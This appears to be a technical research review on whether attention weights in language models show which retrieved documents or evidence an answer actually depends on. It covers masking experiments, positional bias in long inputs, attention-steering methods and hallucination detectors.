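*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) finds the same indirect transfer by blocking attention between particular tokens. Its tests are multiple-choice questions about cause and effect in short passages. The researchers stopped the answer-option tokens in Qwen3-4B from attending to the evidence. On questions about what caused an event or what it led to, blocking this attention in layers 1 to 24 lowered accuracy from 82.7% to 57.9%, while blocking it in all the later layers changed nothing.

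The necessary information from the evidence had apparently reached the options by layer 24, and their attention to the evidence in later layers made no difference to accuracy. For questions about hypothetical changes, even the early block had little effect, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the model relied on its own knowledge.

*Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) reports a similar mismatch across layers in a model that estimates the effect of an intervention and also receives observational data. Attention mass on the observations was highest in layer 7, at 0.56, but replacing that layer's activations with ones from a run without the observations did not change the estimate. The same replacement changed the estimate in the middle layers, where the attention mass was about 0.07.

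The clearest evidence on ordinary text comes from *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026), in which Ok and Lee gave 21 models of up to 9 billion parameters reading tests with four options per question. They blocked attention from the options to the passage and left every other connection intact, so the position that produces the answer could still attend to the whole passage. Even so, average accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. Much of what the models took from the passage must have reached the answer through the option tokens.

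Ok and Lee also put the passage after the options. A token can attend only to earlier tokens, so the options had no access to the passage, while the answer position had full access. Accuracy was 54.5%, nearly the same as with no passage. When they copied the options' internal vectors from the normal order into this order, accuracy rose by 6 points, which is further evidence that those vectors carry information from the passage.

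The effect also occurs with images. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on yes-or-no questions about images, and blocked attention from the answer position to the image in all 36 layers. When the question followed the image, accuracy stayed at 58.8%. The question tokens could still attend to the image and pass on its content. When the question came first and the image stood directly before the answer, the same block lowered accuracy by 9.6 percentage points.

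When the question came last, blocking attention from the answer to the question lowered accuracy only to 53.2%. Abhinandan and colleagues explain that punctuation and formatting tokens after the question already held some of its content. These results are weaker evidence than the reading tests, because accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing and had little room to fall. The results were also less clear when the researchers tried to cut off the intermediate tokens.

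In the PayPal case, a low weight on "Lores" at the answer could therefore mean either that the model ignored the current article or that it had already copied the name to a later position, at the end of the sentence or in the question after the documents. Attention from the answer position alone can't distinguish these explanations. Summing attention from every position doesn't solve this, because most of it goes to neighbouring tokens. Selectors that Allchin trained for the small models on such totals did no better than random selection.

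### An example from number theory

Attention can also fail to match effect in a model that processes no language. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained a two-layer transformer on elliptic curves, a family of cubic equations. The model uses 128 numbers computed from each curve to predict, with about 99% accuracy, whether the curve has rank 0 (finitely many rational solutions) or rank 1 (infinitely many).

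Konda measured a position's effect by running the model on a curve of rank 1 and replacing its internal vector at that position with the one from a curve of rank 0. The score is the fraction of the gap between the model's normal outputs on the two curves that this replacement closes, averaged over 200 pairs.

| Position in the list | Effect of replacing it | Attention weight in one first-layer head |
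|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 11 | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

The position with the largest effect got almost no attention, and the most-attended position wasn't among the ten with the largest effects. Attention was still informative at a coarser level. The numbers at prime positions determine all the others. Seven of the ten positions with the largest effects were prime, and 198 of the 200 first-layer heads in Konda's 50 trained models attended more to prime positions than to the rest.

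The evidence is too weak to call this another case of indirect transfer. The table shows weights from only one of the four heads in the first layer, so another head may have attended to position 31. Alternatively, the value vector at that position may have been long enough to make up for a small weight. The effects are also all small. The example does show that attention can identify the right kind of input and still rank the individual inputs wrongly, as it did with Allchin's obsolete sentences.

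### Limits of these tests

Masking has side effects. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) surrounded one relevant sentence with up to 32,000 tokens of harmless filler. Qwen2.5-1.5B found the answer at least 96% of the time with the filler visible, but only about half the time with it masked. Masked tokens leave a long gap in the position numbers, and the model never encounters such gaps in training. Masking could therefore mislead on a long report, but Allchin's main comparisons are much safer because their texts have only a few hundred tokens and overwriting sentences with invented ones confirmed the main effects of masking.

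Masking can also make a record look unnecessary when it isn't. When only the last record of a chain was visible, Allchin's small models often gave the right answer because it was the only value left in view. This made the other records look unnecessary, but masking any single record in the chain usually changed the answer. A fair comparison with attention therefore needs both tests, masking one record at a time and masking all but one, and a result that depends on only one of them deserves some suspicion.

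The texts are the larger limitation, because sentences that assign codes to names are nearly identical apart from the name and the code. Obsolete sentences may therefore get more attention than an outdated news article would if it were worded differently from the current one. Allchin's results on real documents are more favourable to attention, provided that the model has seen the question. In a test with research papers and readers' questions, keeping only the quarter of the text that received the most attention from the question preserved 75% of the answers that Qwen2.5-7B had got right. Within the same limit, keeping paragraphs that human annotators had marked as evidence preserved 83%, and keeping random paragraphs preserved 38%. But this test shows only whether the needed text is somewhere in the selected quarter, not whether attention identifies the passage behind a particular answer.

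The models are also small, with at most 9 billion parameters in the comparison of obsolete and current sentences and 14 billion in the chained task. Among the Qwen models, attention favoured obsolete sentences less often as size increased, so the problem might shrink further in larger models. But on the chained task, the selected head did worse in the 14-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion one.

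A test that could settle whether attention and dependence agree would use open models with hundreds of billions of parameters and real search results, including superseded articles. Some questions would require two documents. The testers would replace the decisive names and dates with plausible invented ones, so that the models couldn't answer from memory. They would choose attention heads using one set of questions and measure the same heads on another. For every answer, they would record the attention to each document from the question and from the answer, then change the documents one at a time and in pairs to see which changes affect the answer.

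The second view would be strongly supported if the fixed heads ranked the current article above the superseded one, and found both documents of a chain, in nearly every case where altering those documents changed the answer. If the heads failed about as often as they did in Yi and Qwen2.5-14B, an overseer would have to alter the documents to learn which ones an answer depended on.

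## Does lost attention explain evidence missed in long inputs?

Most texts in the previous tests had only a few hundred tokens, but a search assistant may give a model tens of thousands. Models sometimes miss evidence in a long input that they use in a short one. A natural explanation is that a head's attention weights add up to 1, so the evidence gets a smaller share as the input grows, until too little of its information reaches the answer. If so, an overseer could at least treat low attention mass on a passage as a sign that the model may have missed it.

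### Evidence in the middle

The best-known demonstration is *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which tested models on 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. Each question came with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and the rest were those that a search program ranked as most relevant among passages without it. The researchers moved the passage containing the answer to different positions. The table shows accuracy (%) with 20 passages, followed by accuracy with no passages and with only the passage containing the answer.

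| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages | Right passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 | 88.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 | 76.1 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 | 83.4 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy follows a U-shaped curve, and in the middle it is lower than with no passages. By Xia's proposed ratio, the model got 61% of the possible benefit from a passage in first place, 22% from one in last place and slightly less than 0% from one in tenth. By contrast, Claude-1.3's accuracy varied by only about four points, and LongChat-13B's hardly recovered at the end.

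Those models are long out of date, and tests of newer ones have produced different curves. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) reports that the dip in the middle is strongest when the input takes up no more than half of a model's context window. Beyond that, the dip fades and the advantage for evidence at the end grows. *Mixing Matters* (2026) tested different model families on the same ten documents and found that their curves shared only an advantage for evidence at the end. Rearranging the prompt could change a curve as much as switching to another family. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that fact-checking with inputs of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens was still more accurate when the evidence was near the start or end, but Qwen3 models were less sensitive to position than Llama models.

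Models can still fail badly on long inputs. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed a maths problem in about 64,000 tokens of filler. Three models solved the problem 90% to 96% of the time when it was at the end of the input, but only 0%, 8% and 56% of the time when it was in the middle. Repeating the problem at the end raised accuracy to between 78% and 96%. In another test, all nine models did worse in the middle, but the drop was statistically significant for only one.

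There is less evidence about the strongest commercial models. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) put the same piece of evidence at four positions among neutral text and asked models how strongly they believed a claim. Putting the evidence first changed Qwen3's stated belief more than putting it later, and changed Claude Opus 5's less. GPT-5.6-sol showed no detectable difference. The test measured stated belief, not the ability to find a fact in a long report.

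Position may also matter less with real search results than with one good passage among controlled fillers. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) found that for more than 60% of questions, the ten highest-ranked passages included at least one that was highly distracting. A bad position weakens distracting passages as well as useful ones, so the overall effect of position was marginal. Putting passages in a model's preferred positions worked no better than shuffling them. So without testing the particular model, an overseer can't infer from the position of the current PayPal article that the model overlooked it.

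### Separating position from relevance

Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, asked whether attention explained the U-shaped curve. They repeated the 2023 test with Vicuna-7B, an open model. They measured the attention on each document at the step where the answer begins, averaging the weights over the document's tokens and over all heads and layers. Documents near the start and the end got more attention, even after the researchers shuffled them. The researchers also looked at questions that the model got wrong when the right document was in tenth place. In 74% of these cases, the document most similar in wording to the wrong answer was in the half that got more attention.

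They then treated the attention on document d at position k as a sum of two parts:

attention(d, k) ≈ relevance(d) + bias(k)

If this is right, the difference in attention between two documents should be about the same wherever the pair is placed. The differences at one position and at another had a rank correlation of 0.76, so the sum is a fair approximation. To remove the bias, one puts a meaningless dummy document at the same position and subtracts its attention:

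attention(d, k) − attention(dummy, k) ≈ relevance(d) − relevance(dummy)

The last term is the same for every document, so it doesn't affect their order. Suppose the outdated PayPal article is first and gets attention of 0.09, while the current one is tenth and gets 0.05. If the dummy gets 0.08 in first place and 0.02 in tenth, the corrected scores are 0.01 for the outdated article and 0.03 for the current one, so the current article now ranks higher.

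This correction made attention much better at locating the evidence. When the right document was in the middle of 20, uncorrected attention ranked it among the top three 21% of the time, so an overseer relying on it would have done little better than guessing, which succeeds 15% of the time. Corrected attention ranked it among the top three 68% of the time. So the model's attention did respond to the right document, but the effect of position obscured that response.

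Hsieh and colleagues next changed the model's attention while it was answering. They used a softmax to turn the corrected scores into a target share for each document, then rescaled the weights on each document to match its share, keeping the total weight on all documents the same. They did this in every head of the last 16 of the model's 32 layers. The table shows accuracy (%) before and after the change, with 20 documents. Tulu is a second open model. The fictional people come from articles written by GPT-4, so no model could know about them from training.

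| Model and questions | Right document first | Tenth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, Google questions | 71.9 → 66.4 | 47.3 → 56.2 | 50.7 → 51.8 |
| Tulu, Google questions | 56.9 → 57.2 | 35.3 → 43.1 | 46.6 → 61.5 |
| Vicuna, fictional people | 53.7 → 57.8 | 43.6 → 51.2 | 60.2 → 68.8 |
| Tulu, fictional people | 80.4 → 82.2 | 60.3 → 75.2 | 95.8 → 96.1 |

With both 10 and 20 documents, accuracy rose by 5 to 15 percentage points when the evidence was in the middle. The text and order of the documents stayed the same, so the change in attention must have caused the gains. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, and it counts against the idea that attention weights don't affect answers.

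Attention that depends on position is one cause of the missed evidence in these two models, but probably not the only one. With the evidence at the end, accuracy rose in every case after the correction, when it should have fallen if the correction had only removed an unfair advantage. The softmax probably also concentrates attention on the documents that seem relevant, which would help at any position. The correction also left much of the gap in place. With the evidence in tenth place, Vicuna answered 56.2% of the Google questions correctly, still far below the 71.9% it had reached with the evidence first.

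Papers also disagree about where the bias comes from. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives it from the architecture. The rule that tokens can attend only to earlier ones favours the start, and the running sum favours the end. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), a different paper from the 2023 one, attributes the bias to training on a mixture of tasks, some requiring distant information and others recent information. The two accounts are compatible if training strengthens or weakens a tendency that the architecture creates.

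### Does length itself do damage?

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, found that hiding the other tokens in a long input didn't solve the problem of missed evidence. It should have if evidence goes missing because those tokens take attention away from it. Their experiments used short problems in arithmetic, school maths, general knowledge and programming, each split into the information needed and the question, with up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the two.

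When Du and colleagues padded 1,000 general-knowledge problems with essays, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the information and the question word for word in 970 of them, yet its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%. The researchers then replaced the essays with blank space, and finally masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the information and the question. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy fell from 97% to 47% on sums of three variables, from 86% to 67% on school maths and from 57% to 7% on programming. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell by between 8 and 34 points. Since the models could not attend to the masked tokens, those tokens could not have diluted their attention, and the researchers concluded that length alone reduces accuracy.

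They also found a partial remedy, which was to have Mistral recite the relevant information and then solve the problem from a new, short prompt. On school maths problems accompanied by about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised its accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. The result fits their conclusion, but the remedy would also work if the essays had been competing for attention, since the short prompt removes them.

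Liu disputes that these losses are due to length, because masking leaves the gaps in position numbers described in the previous section. By this argument, a fair test needs filler that is visible but harmless. Liu built a test that places a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" at a random depth in the text and ends with a question about the river's code. The surrounding text was either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or made of similar statements giving codes for other nouns, and sometimes for the river too.

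Neutral text barely reduced accuracy in four of the five models, which had 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. When statements about codes replaced the neutral text, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

Most of the loss came from rival statements, which gave the river a different code. Liu measured the loss as the natural logarithm of how many times less probable the correct code became than in a short text. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the average loss was 0.02 to 0.34 without a rival, depending on the model, and 1.38 to 3.24 with at least one. On Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens, one rival produced a loss of 1.37, making the correct code about a quarter as probable as in the short text. With six or more rivals, the loss was 3.45, which left about 3% of the original probability. Statements of the same form about codes for other nouns explained less than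 0.3% of the variation.

Nothing in the setup marks one of the river's codes as the right one. If a text gives two codes in identical sentences, even a perfect reader could only guess, with an expected loss of about 0.69. The models did worse than that, but Liu's results partly reflect the ambiguity of the question rather than a failure to find evidence. The two PayPal articles also conflict, but their dates give the model a reason to prefer one.

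Liu's experiment is also less conclusive about reasoning than about retrieval. On general-knowledge questions, Liu reproduced Du and colleagues' result, with two other models losing 11 to 18 points at 30,000 masked tokens. The only comparison with visible filler used 4,096 tokens on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Accuracy was 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with neutral text, 53.9% with the same text masked and 36.0% with blank space. Blank space evidently lowers accuracy, although Du and colleagues treated it as harmless filler. It is still unknown whether 30,000 tokens of ordinary text would hurt reasoning, and both sides could be right about different tasks.

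### How rivals dilute attention

The softmax formula suggests why a few rival tokens can do more harm than thousands of neutral ones. The weight on the evidence, a, is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all tokens' scores.

Suppose, treating each statement as one token, that the evidence has a score of 5 and that 1,000 neutral tokens each have a score of −5. The evidence contributes e⁵, or about 148.4, and the neutral tokens together contribute only 6.7:

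a = 148.4 / (148.4 + 6.7) ≈ 0.96

Three rivals that also score 5 each contribute as much as the evidence does:

a = 148.4 / (4 × 148.4 + 6.7) ≈ 0.25

It would take about 66,000 more neutral tokens to reduce the weight as much as the three rivals do. But added length has this little effect only if neutral tokens score very low. If they scored −1 instead of −5, the original 1,000 would contribute 368 in total and reduce the evidence's weight to 0.29, even with no rivals. How much a long document dilutes attention therefore depends on how much higher a head scores the relevant text than the rest.

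Liu checked whether attention in real models follows this pattern and whether it predicts the loss. For each model and setting, Liu selected the eight heads that put the most attention on the evidence in a short text. In every trial, Liu measured the attention mass from the last token of the question to the evidence, averaged over these heads. This average was 0.51 to 0.77 in short texts, depending on the model, and 0.17 to 0.31 when the evidence was among statements about codes.

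Across 126,473 trials with texts of 512 to 2,048 tokens, the negative logarithm of the attention mass explained 35% to 58% of the variance in the loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the length explained 2% to 8%. In texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, attention explained 32% of the variance on Qwen2.5-1.5B and length explained 2%. On Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 33% and 3%. Adding the number of rivals to attention mass explained at most 4 more percentage points, as expected if rivals interfere by drawing attention away from the evidence.

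On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the attention mass fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. This model could apparently lose about half of its usual attention to the evidence without harm. Other models had different thresholds.

When no text conflicted with the evidence, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variance, though the losses in those trials were small, so there was little to explain. The result still matters for an overseer because, in Liu's data, attention mass mainly indicates how much conflicting text surrounds the evidence. It is much less useful for explaining why a model missed a fact that nothing in the input contradicted.

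These results all come from one artificial task and models of at most 3 billion parameters. Liu also didn't change the attention, so the results can't show that lost attention caused the wrong answers. A rival statement could reduce attention to the evidence and separately make its own code more probable.

### Raising attention while the model answers

In *DYSCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did change attention, in models of up to 32 billion parameters. They first examined a task in which the model follows a path through a long list of connections, finding the next one at each step. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy per step fell from over 90% to about 20% as the list grew to 32,000 tokens. At most steps, the query-focused retrieval heads described earlier still ranked the right connection in the top 5% by attention, but the attention mass on it fell sharply, roughly in line with accuracy.

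Their method, DySCO, strengthens that signal in three stages before each new token:

1. It averages the attention weights of selected retrieval heads, and blends the result with the average from earlier steps.
2. It selects the tokens with the highest averages until they account for 95% or 97.5% of the total, up to a maximum of 8,192 tokens.
3. It adds log β to the scores of these tokens in every head of the model, where β is a number greater than 1, and then generates the next token.

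Adding log β to a token's score multiplies its term in the softmax by β. In the example where 1,000 neutral tokens with a score of −1 left the evidence with a weight of 0.29, a β of 4 would raise that weight to 0.62. If the evidence instead had three rivals with the same score, the heads would probably select them too, so all four terms would grow equally and the evidence would stay at 0.25. DySCO should therefore help when irrelevant text dilutes attention, but it can't be expected to decide which of two conflicting articles is current.

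With a list of 16,000 tokens, DySCO raised accuracy on the path task from 19% to 33% in Qwen3-8B and from 32% to 46% in Qwen3-32B. On LongBench v2, a set of difficult questions about realistic long documents, it raised Qwen3-8B's score from 43.4 to 51.2 at 64,000 tokens. This result is more convincing because two controls scored lower. The score was 47.0 when random heads chose the tokens, and 47.5 when DySCO chose them once at the start and kept them. Sharpening all attention equally, without selecting tokens, gave smaller and less consistent gains on the path task.

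So attention to the selected tokens does affect the answers, and the choice of heads used to select them matters. But random heads achieved almost half of the gain on LongBench v2, perhaps because they also respond weakly to relevant text. The extra attention also recovered little of the accuracy lost when the list grew longer. On the path task, Qwen3-8B scored 57% with 4,000 tokens without DySCO. With 32,000 tokens, it scored 1% without DySCO and 2% with it. Either the method doesn't restore enough attention to the right connection, or something besides attention fails in long inputs.

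Training can also increase both attention and accuracy. In *LONGCRAFTER*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two open models on 2,000 long examples whose answers quote the evidence for each step of the reasoning. When one of 20 documents was relevant, these models found it almost every time at all five positions tested. Models trained on other data became less accurate as the document moved later, with accuracy falling to about 40% in one case. The models trained on the 2,000 examples also had the highest attention mass on the evidence at every position, averaged over the steps of the answer and over all heads and layers.

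This is weaker evidence about causes than DySCO provides, because training changes the whole model, and greater attention may accompany better reading without causing it. A model that has learned to quote its evidence also presumably attends to that evidence while copying it, so the measure could rise even if the final answer didn't come from that evidence.

### From many trials to one answer

Liu's percentages describe a trend, and attention is a weaker guide to any single trial. In the best case, attention explained 58% of the variance, so using it to predict the loss on one trial would still give a typical error about 65% as large as always guessing the average. That ratio is about 81% in the worst of the five models, and at least 95% when the text contains no rival. Liu also knew in advance which sentence was the evidence, whereas an overseer who sees low attention mass on one of 20 documents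 may not know whether the model needed that document.

A threshold such as 0.35 therefore can't show whether a particular answer used a particular passage. The threshold varies between models, and it would give false alarms in cases like Allchin's, where models answered correctly while attending more to obsolete records than to the current one.

To settle whether lost attention causes the missed evidence, researchers would have to both lower and raise the attention on that evidence without changing the text or any position number. They could take questions that a model answers correctly from a short text and lower the attention on the evidence to the level measured in a long text. If lost attention is the cause, the model should fail about as often as it does with the long text. They would also raise the attention in the long text to the level measured in the short one and check whether accuracy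 recovers fully. If it doesn't, some other effect of length must be at work, as Du and colleagues believe.

The experiment would also need a wrong passage for comparison. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, notes that moving, emphasising and removing a passage test different causes, and recommends including a case in which the emphasised passage is wrong. In the PayPal case, raising attention on the outdated article should make "Chriss" more probable. If it made "Lores" more probable instead, the extra attention would be helping the model in some general way rather than by supplying what the article states.

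## Do models attend to the right evidence and still answer wrongly?

A model can also attend to the right evidence and still answer wrongly. Suppose a model receives only the current PayPal article, which states that Enrique Lores replaced Alex Chriss. Several heads put large weights on that sentence, but the model answers "Chriss". It may have misread the sentence and confused the man who left with his replacement. Or the heads may have picked up "Lores" correctly, but the model's parametric memory of "Chriss" had a stronger effect on the answer. A third possibility is that the attention on the article made no difference to the answer. An overseer could fix a misreading by rewording the article, but that would do little against a strong memory.

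### Right region, wrong answer

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, studied such failures in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. These models split an image into patches and treat each patch as a token, so their attention heads assign weights to parts of the picture. The researchers used images in which people had marked the region needed for the answer. In each layer, they averaged the weights over all heads and compared those on patches inside the marked region with those on patches outside it.

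Early layers attended mostly to the text of the question. Deeper layers favoured the marked region, whether the answer was right or wrong. But these are averages over many questions, so they don't show how often the model attended to the marked region when it answered wrongly. It could have missed that region many times without changing the overall pattern.

The researchers then used attention to highlight the evidence. They chose the 10% of layers that best located the marked regions, darkened the parts of the image that got little attention in those layers, and asked the question again. Across eight models and four tasks that involve reading text in images, accuracy rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points, and by 11.1 in LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Merely instructing the models to look at the evidence changed accuracy by less than one point.

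For technical reasons, LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 received images highlighted with Qwen2.5-VL's attention instead of their own. LLaVA-NeXT's gain, the largest, therefore doesn't show that it had attended to the right place itself. The four models that used attention from their own family gained 4.6 to 6.5 points. Most errors remained. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 73.4% to 78.4%, which removed about a fifth of its errors.

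Attention does differ between right and wrong answers in selected heads. *Look at Where You Think* (Wang, Wu and Wang, 2026) found this with questions about small objects in large photographs. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, five selected heads put 22.1% of their attention to the image on the evidence when the answer was right and 11.0% when it was wrong. Accuracy was 63.4% in the quarter of questions where this share was lowest and 90.7% in the quarter where it was highest.

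In a second model, Qwen3.5-4B, high attention was a weaker sign that an answer was right. Wang and colleagues measured four heads at the end of the question, before the model began its written reasoning. The heads gave the evidence more than an even share of their attention in 80% of the right answers and 55% of the wrong ones. The model got 162 questions right and 29 wrong, so about 89% of the answers with above-even attention were right, only slightly more than the 85% overall. Low attention was a useful warning, since about 71% of the answers were right when the evidence got an even share or less.

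*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested a cruder measure, how concentrated a model's attention is, regardless of where in the image it falls. Across three models, this had practically no correlation with correctness. But masking the 30% of patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in one model and 11.3 in another. This suggests that the models used those patches, even though concentrated attention did not show that they had interpreted them correctly.

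### Wrong answers that depend on the right sound

In *TRACE*, Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) report an even closer link between wrong answers and the right evidence. They asked five audio models yes-or-no questions about synthetic ten-second recordings, such as whether a dog barked before a door slammed. Between 66.6% and 72.5% of the wrong answers were "grounded" in the sounds that the question was about.

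The paper's grounding score is based on Shapley values, not attention weights, although the paper describes this as attention. The researchers estimate a Shapley value for each half-second window of the recording by silencing windows in random orders and measuring how each one changes the model's score for its own answer relative to the opposite answer. An answer counts as grounded if the relevant sounds receive more attribution per second than the recording does on average.

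TRACE therefore measures influence, as defined in this report, which makes it stronger evidence than an attention map that the models had not simply ignored the relevant sounds. But the threshold is easy to pass, and wrong answers passed it about as often as answers in general:

| Model | Accuracy | Grounded, all questions | Grounded, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo Next | 55.0% | 73.1% | 71.2% |
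| Audio Flamingo 3 | 63.0% | 71.6% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 67.8% | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| Kimi-Audio | 69.3% | 69.1% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 78.4% | 72.4% | 72.5% |

In two models, the relevant sounds had a larger share of the attribution when the answer was wrong. The share was 0.367 for wrong answers and 0.307 for right ones in Audio Flamingo Next, and 0.364 and 0.324 in Qwen3-Omni. The Qwen3-Omni difference is too small to rely on, because each estimate comes from only five random orders and Morais and colleagues don't interpret differences between models below about 0.05.

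They also altered recordings so that the correct answer changed, for example by reversing the order of two sounds. The models changed their answers in only 22.8% to 45.9% of these cases. One explanation is that the models misread the recordings, registering both sounds but getting their order wrong. Another is that something else outweighed the sounds, perhaps the general tendency to answer "no" that most of the models had.

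### Documents against memory

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known account of overruling in RAG. It proposes that some attention heads copy information from the documents into the model's running sum, while later feed-forward layers add parametric memory. If the heads contribute too little or the feed-forward layers too much, the answer departs from the documents. The researchers call this a hallucination, even if the model had the correct text in its context.

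They measure the two contributions separately for each generated token. For the documents, they take the 10% of document tokens to which a head gives the most weight, average those tokens' vectors from the last layer, and compare the average, e, with the generated token's vector, x:

external context score = cos(e, x)

The score is high if the token is similar in meaning to the text that the head attended to. For memory, they convert the running sum just before and just after a feed-forward layer into probabilities for the next token, and measure how much the layer changed them:

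parametric knowledge score = JSD(P before, P after)

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The ReDeEP detector adds up the parametric scores of selected layers, subtracts the context scores of selected heads, and flags an answer if the weighted total is high.

In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher average context scores in truthful answers than in hallucinated ones. Parametric scores in the later layers were higher in hallucinated answers. Replacing the attention scores of copying heads with random noise made truthful answers less probable, and so did multiplying the output of selected feed-forward layers by ten. Each change had a larger effect than the same change elsewhere in the model. This shows that these components can affect whether an answer stays truthful, but not that they caused the model's ordinary errors.

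Sun and colleagues also found which part of the document received the highest average attention when the model hallucinated, and had GPT-4o judge whether it was the part that the answer conflicted with. It was in 77.5% of cases. They conclude that the model usually attended to the right text and lost the information afterwards. However, a model that misreads a sentence would also attend to it, so the figure doesn't show that the model's memorized knowledge overrode the document.

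Later work has weakened the case for ReDeEP. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) points out that the main test set, RAGTruth, mixes three tasks, and that about 86% of Llama-2-7B's answers on one of them contained hallucinations. A rule that flags every answer on that task and no others had an AUC of 0.712, compared with 0.733 and 0.746 for the two versions of ReDeEP. On question answering alone, the version tested in the paper had an AUC of 0.636. With Llama-3-8B and settings tuned on RAGTruth, it did no better than chance on a second dataset.

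Researchers also disagree about the explanation. *InterpDetect* (2025) builds on the two scores, but *LUMINA* (2025) objects that nobody had validated them as measures of how much a model uses its documents or its memory. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) found stronger feed-forward activity when two Llama models cited the correct source than when they cited a wrong one. Models may therefore use memory to confirm a document as well as to override it. But this result concerns the token that names the source, and the activity may differ at the token that states the fact.

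Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from ReDeEP. They traced how information moved through Llama-3-8B as it answered questions that require combining several passages. When the passages included distracting text, wrong answers tended to depend too much on retrieved text that superficially matched the question, and too little on the question itself. Each account could be correct for different errors. Models do overrule retrieved text, as Basu and colleagues' experiments with altered facts showed, but the evidence doesn't establish that this is the usual reason for a wrong answer in RAG.

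### Information that arrives but doesn't decide the answer

*Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) shows more directly that attention can bring information to the answer position without determining the answer. Qwen3.6-27B received a short passage and a table that assigned a symbol to each of four languages. It had to give the symbol for the passage's language.

Mazaheri ran the model on a second passage in a different language and copied one attention layer's output at the last few positions into the first run. A tool that translates the model's internal vectors into words then showed a shift towards the second language. If the model had relied on the copied information, it would have switched to that language's symbol from the table, but it did so in only 1 of 80 pairs. Copying the whole running sum at the same layer made it switch in 29 of the 80.

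The attention output raised the score of the second language's symbol about a seventh as much as the running sum did. But the two copies changed the tool's readout by nearly the same amount, so the readout alone would not have shown which copy was more likely to change the answer.

The experiment concerns the language of a passage, not a fact stated in a document, and later layers could still attend to the original passage and restore the original language. It is still a reason to be cautious about attention weights, which give even less information than the readout did.

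### Could the models be misreading?

Perhaps most of these models used the evidence but misunderstood it. In *Magnifying What Matters*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models that read text from images of pages. In four models, attention to the relevant words was almost as high for wrong answers as for right ones. The researchers then redrew the pages, enlarging only those words to one and a half times their original size.

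Of the 1,000 questions, Qwen3-VL-8B had originally got 685 wrong. With the words enlarged, it answered 219 of these correctly, about a third, but got 55 wrong that it had previously got right. The wording was unchanged, so the model had probably failed to make out some of the text the first time. But larger words also occupy more patches and stand out from the rest of the page, so the change may have helped by drawing more attention to them.

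Commercial models provide similar evidence. In *VELD-QA* (2026), a test on long documents, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro received every page they needed, along with other retrieved pages. Their accuracy was 25.9 and 19.9 points lower than when they received only the needed pages. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the correct page but gave the wrong value. For GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models tested, the loss was only 1.9 to 4.2 points, so this kind of error may be much rarer in stronger models.

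Small models seem to fail differently. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B the correct passage and sorted its failures by type. In only 8% of them did the model name the wrong person or thing from the passage, such as answering that Liam Neeson directed *Schindler's List*. In 73%, the answer had no overlap with the passage, which looks more like ignoring or overruling the passage than misreading it. The wording of an answer doesn't show whether the model ignored the passage or overruled it, because the answer may come from memory in either case.

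### An experiment that could tell the difference

Attention weights can't identify the cause of a wrong answer, because they can be identical in cases of misreading, overruling and disuse. A head's output, Σⱼ αⱼ vⱼ, depends on the value vectors v as well as the attention weights α. In a misreading, a large weight may fall on a value vector that favours the wrong name. In overruling, the value vector favours the right name, but a larger term elsewhere in the running sum outweighs it. In disuse, the value vector contributes almost nothing, or later layers cancel its contribution.

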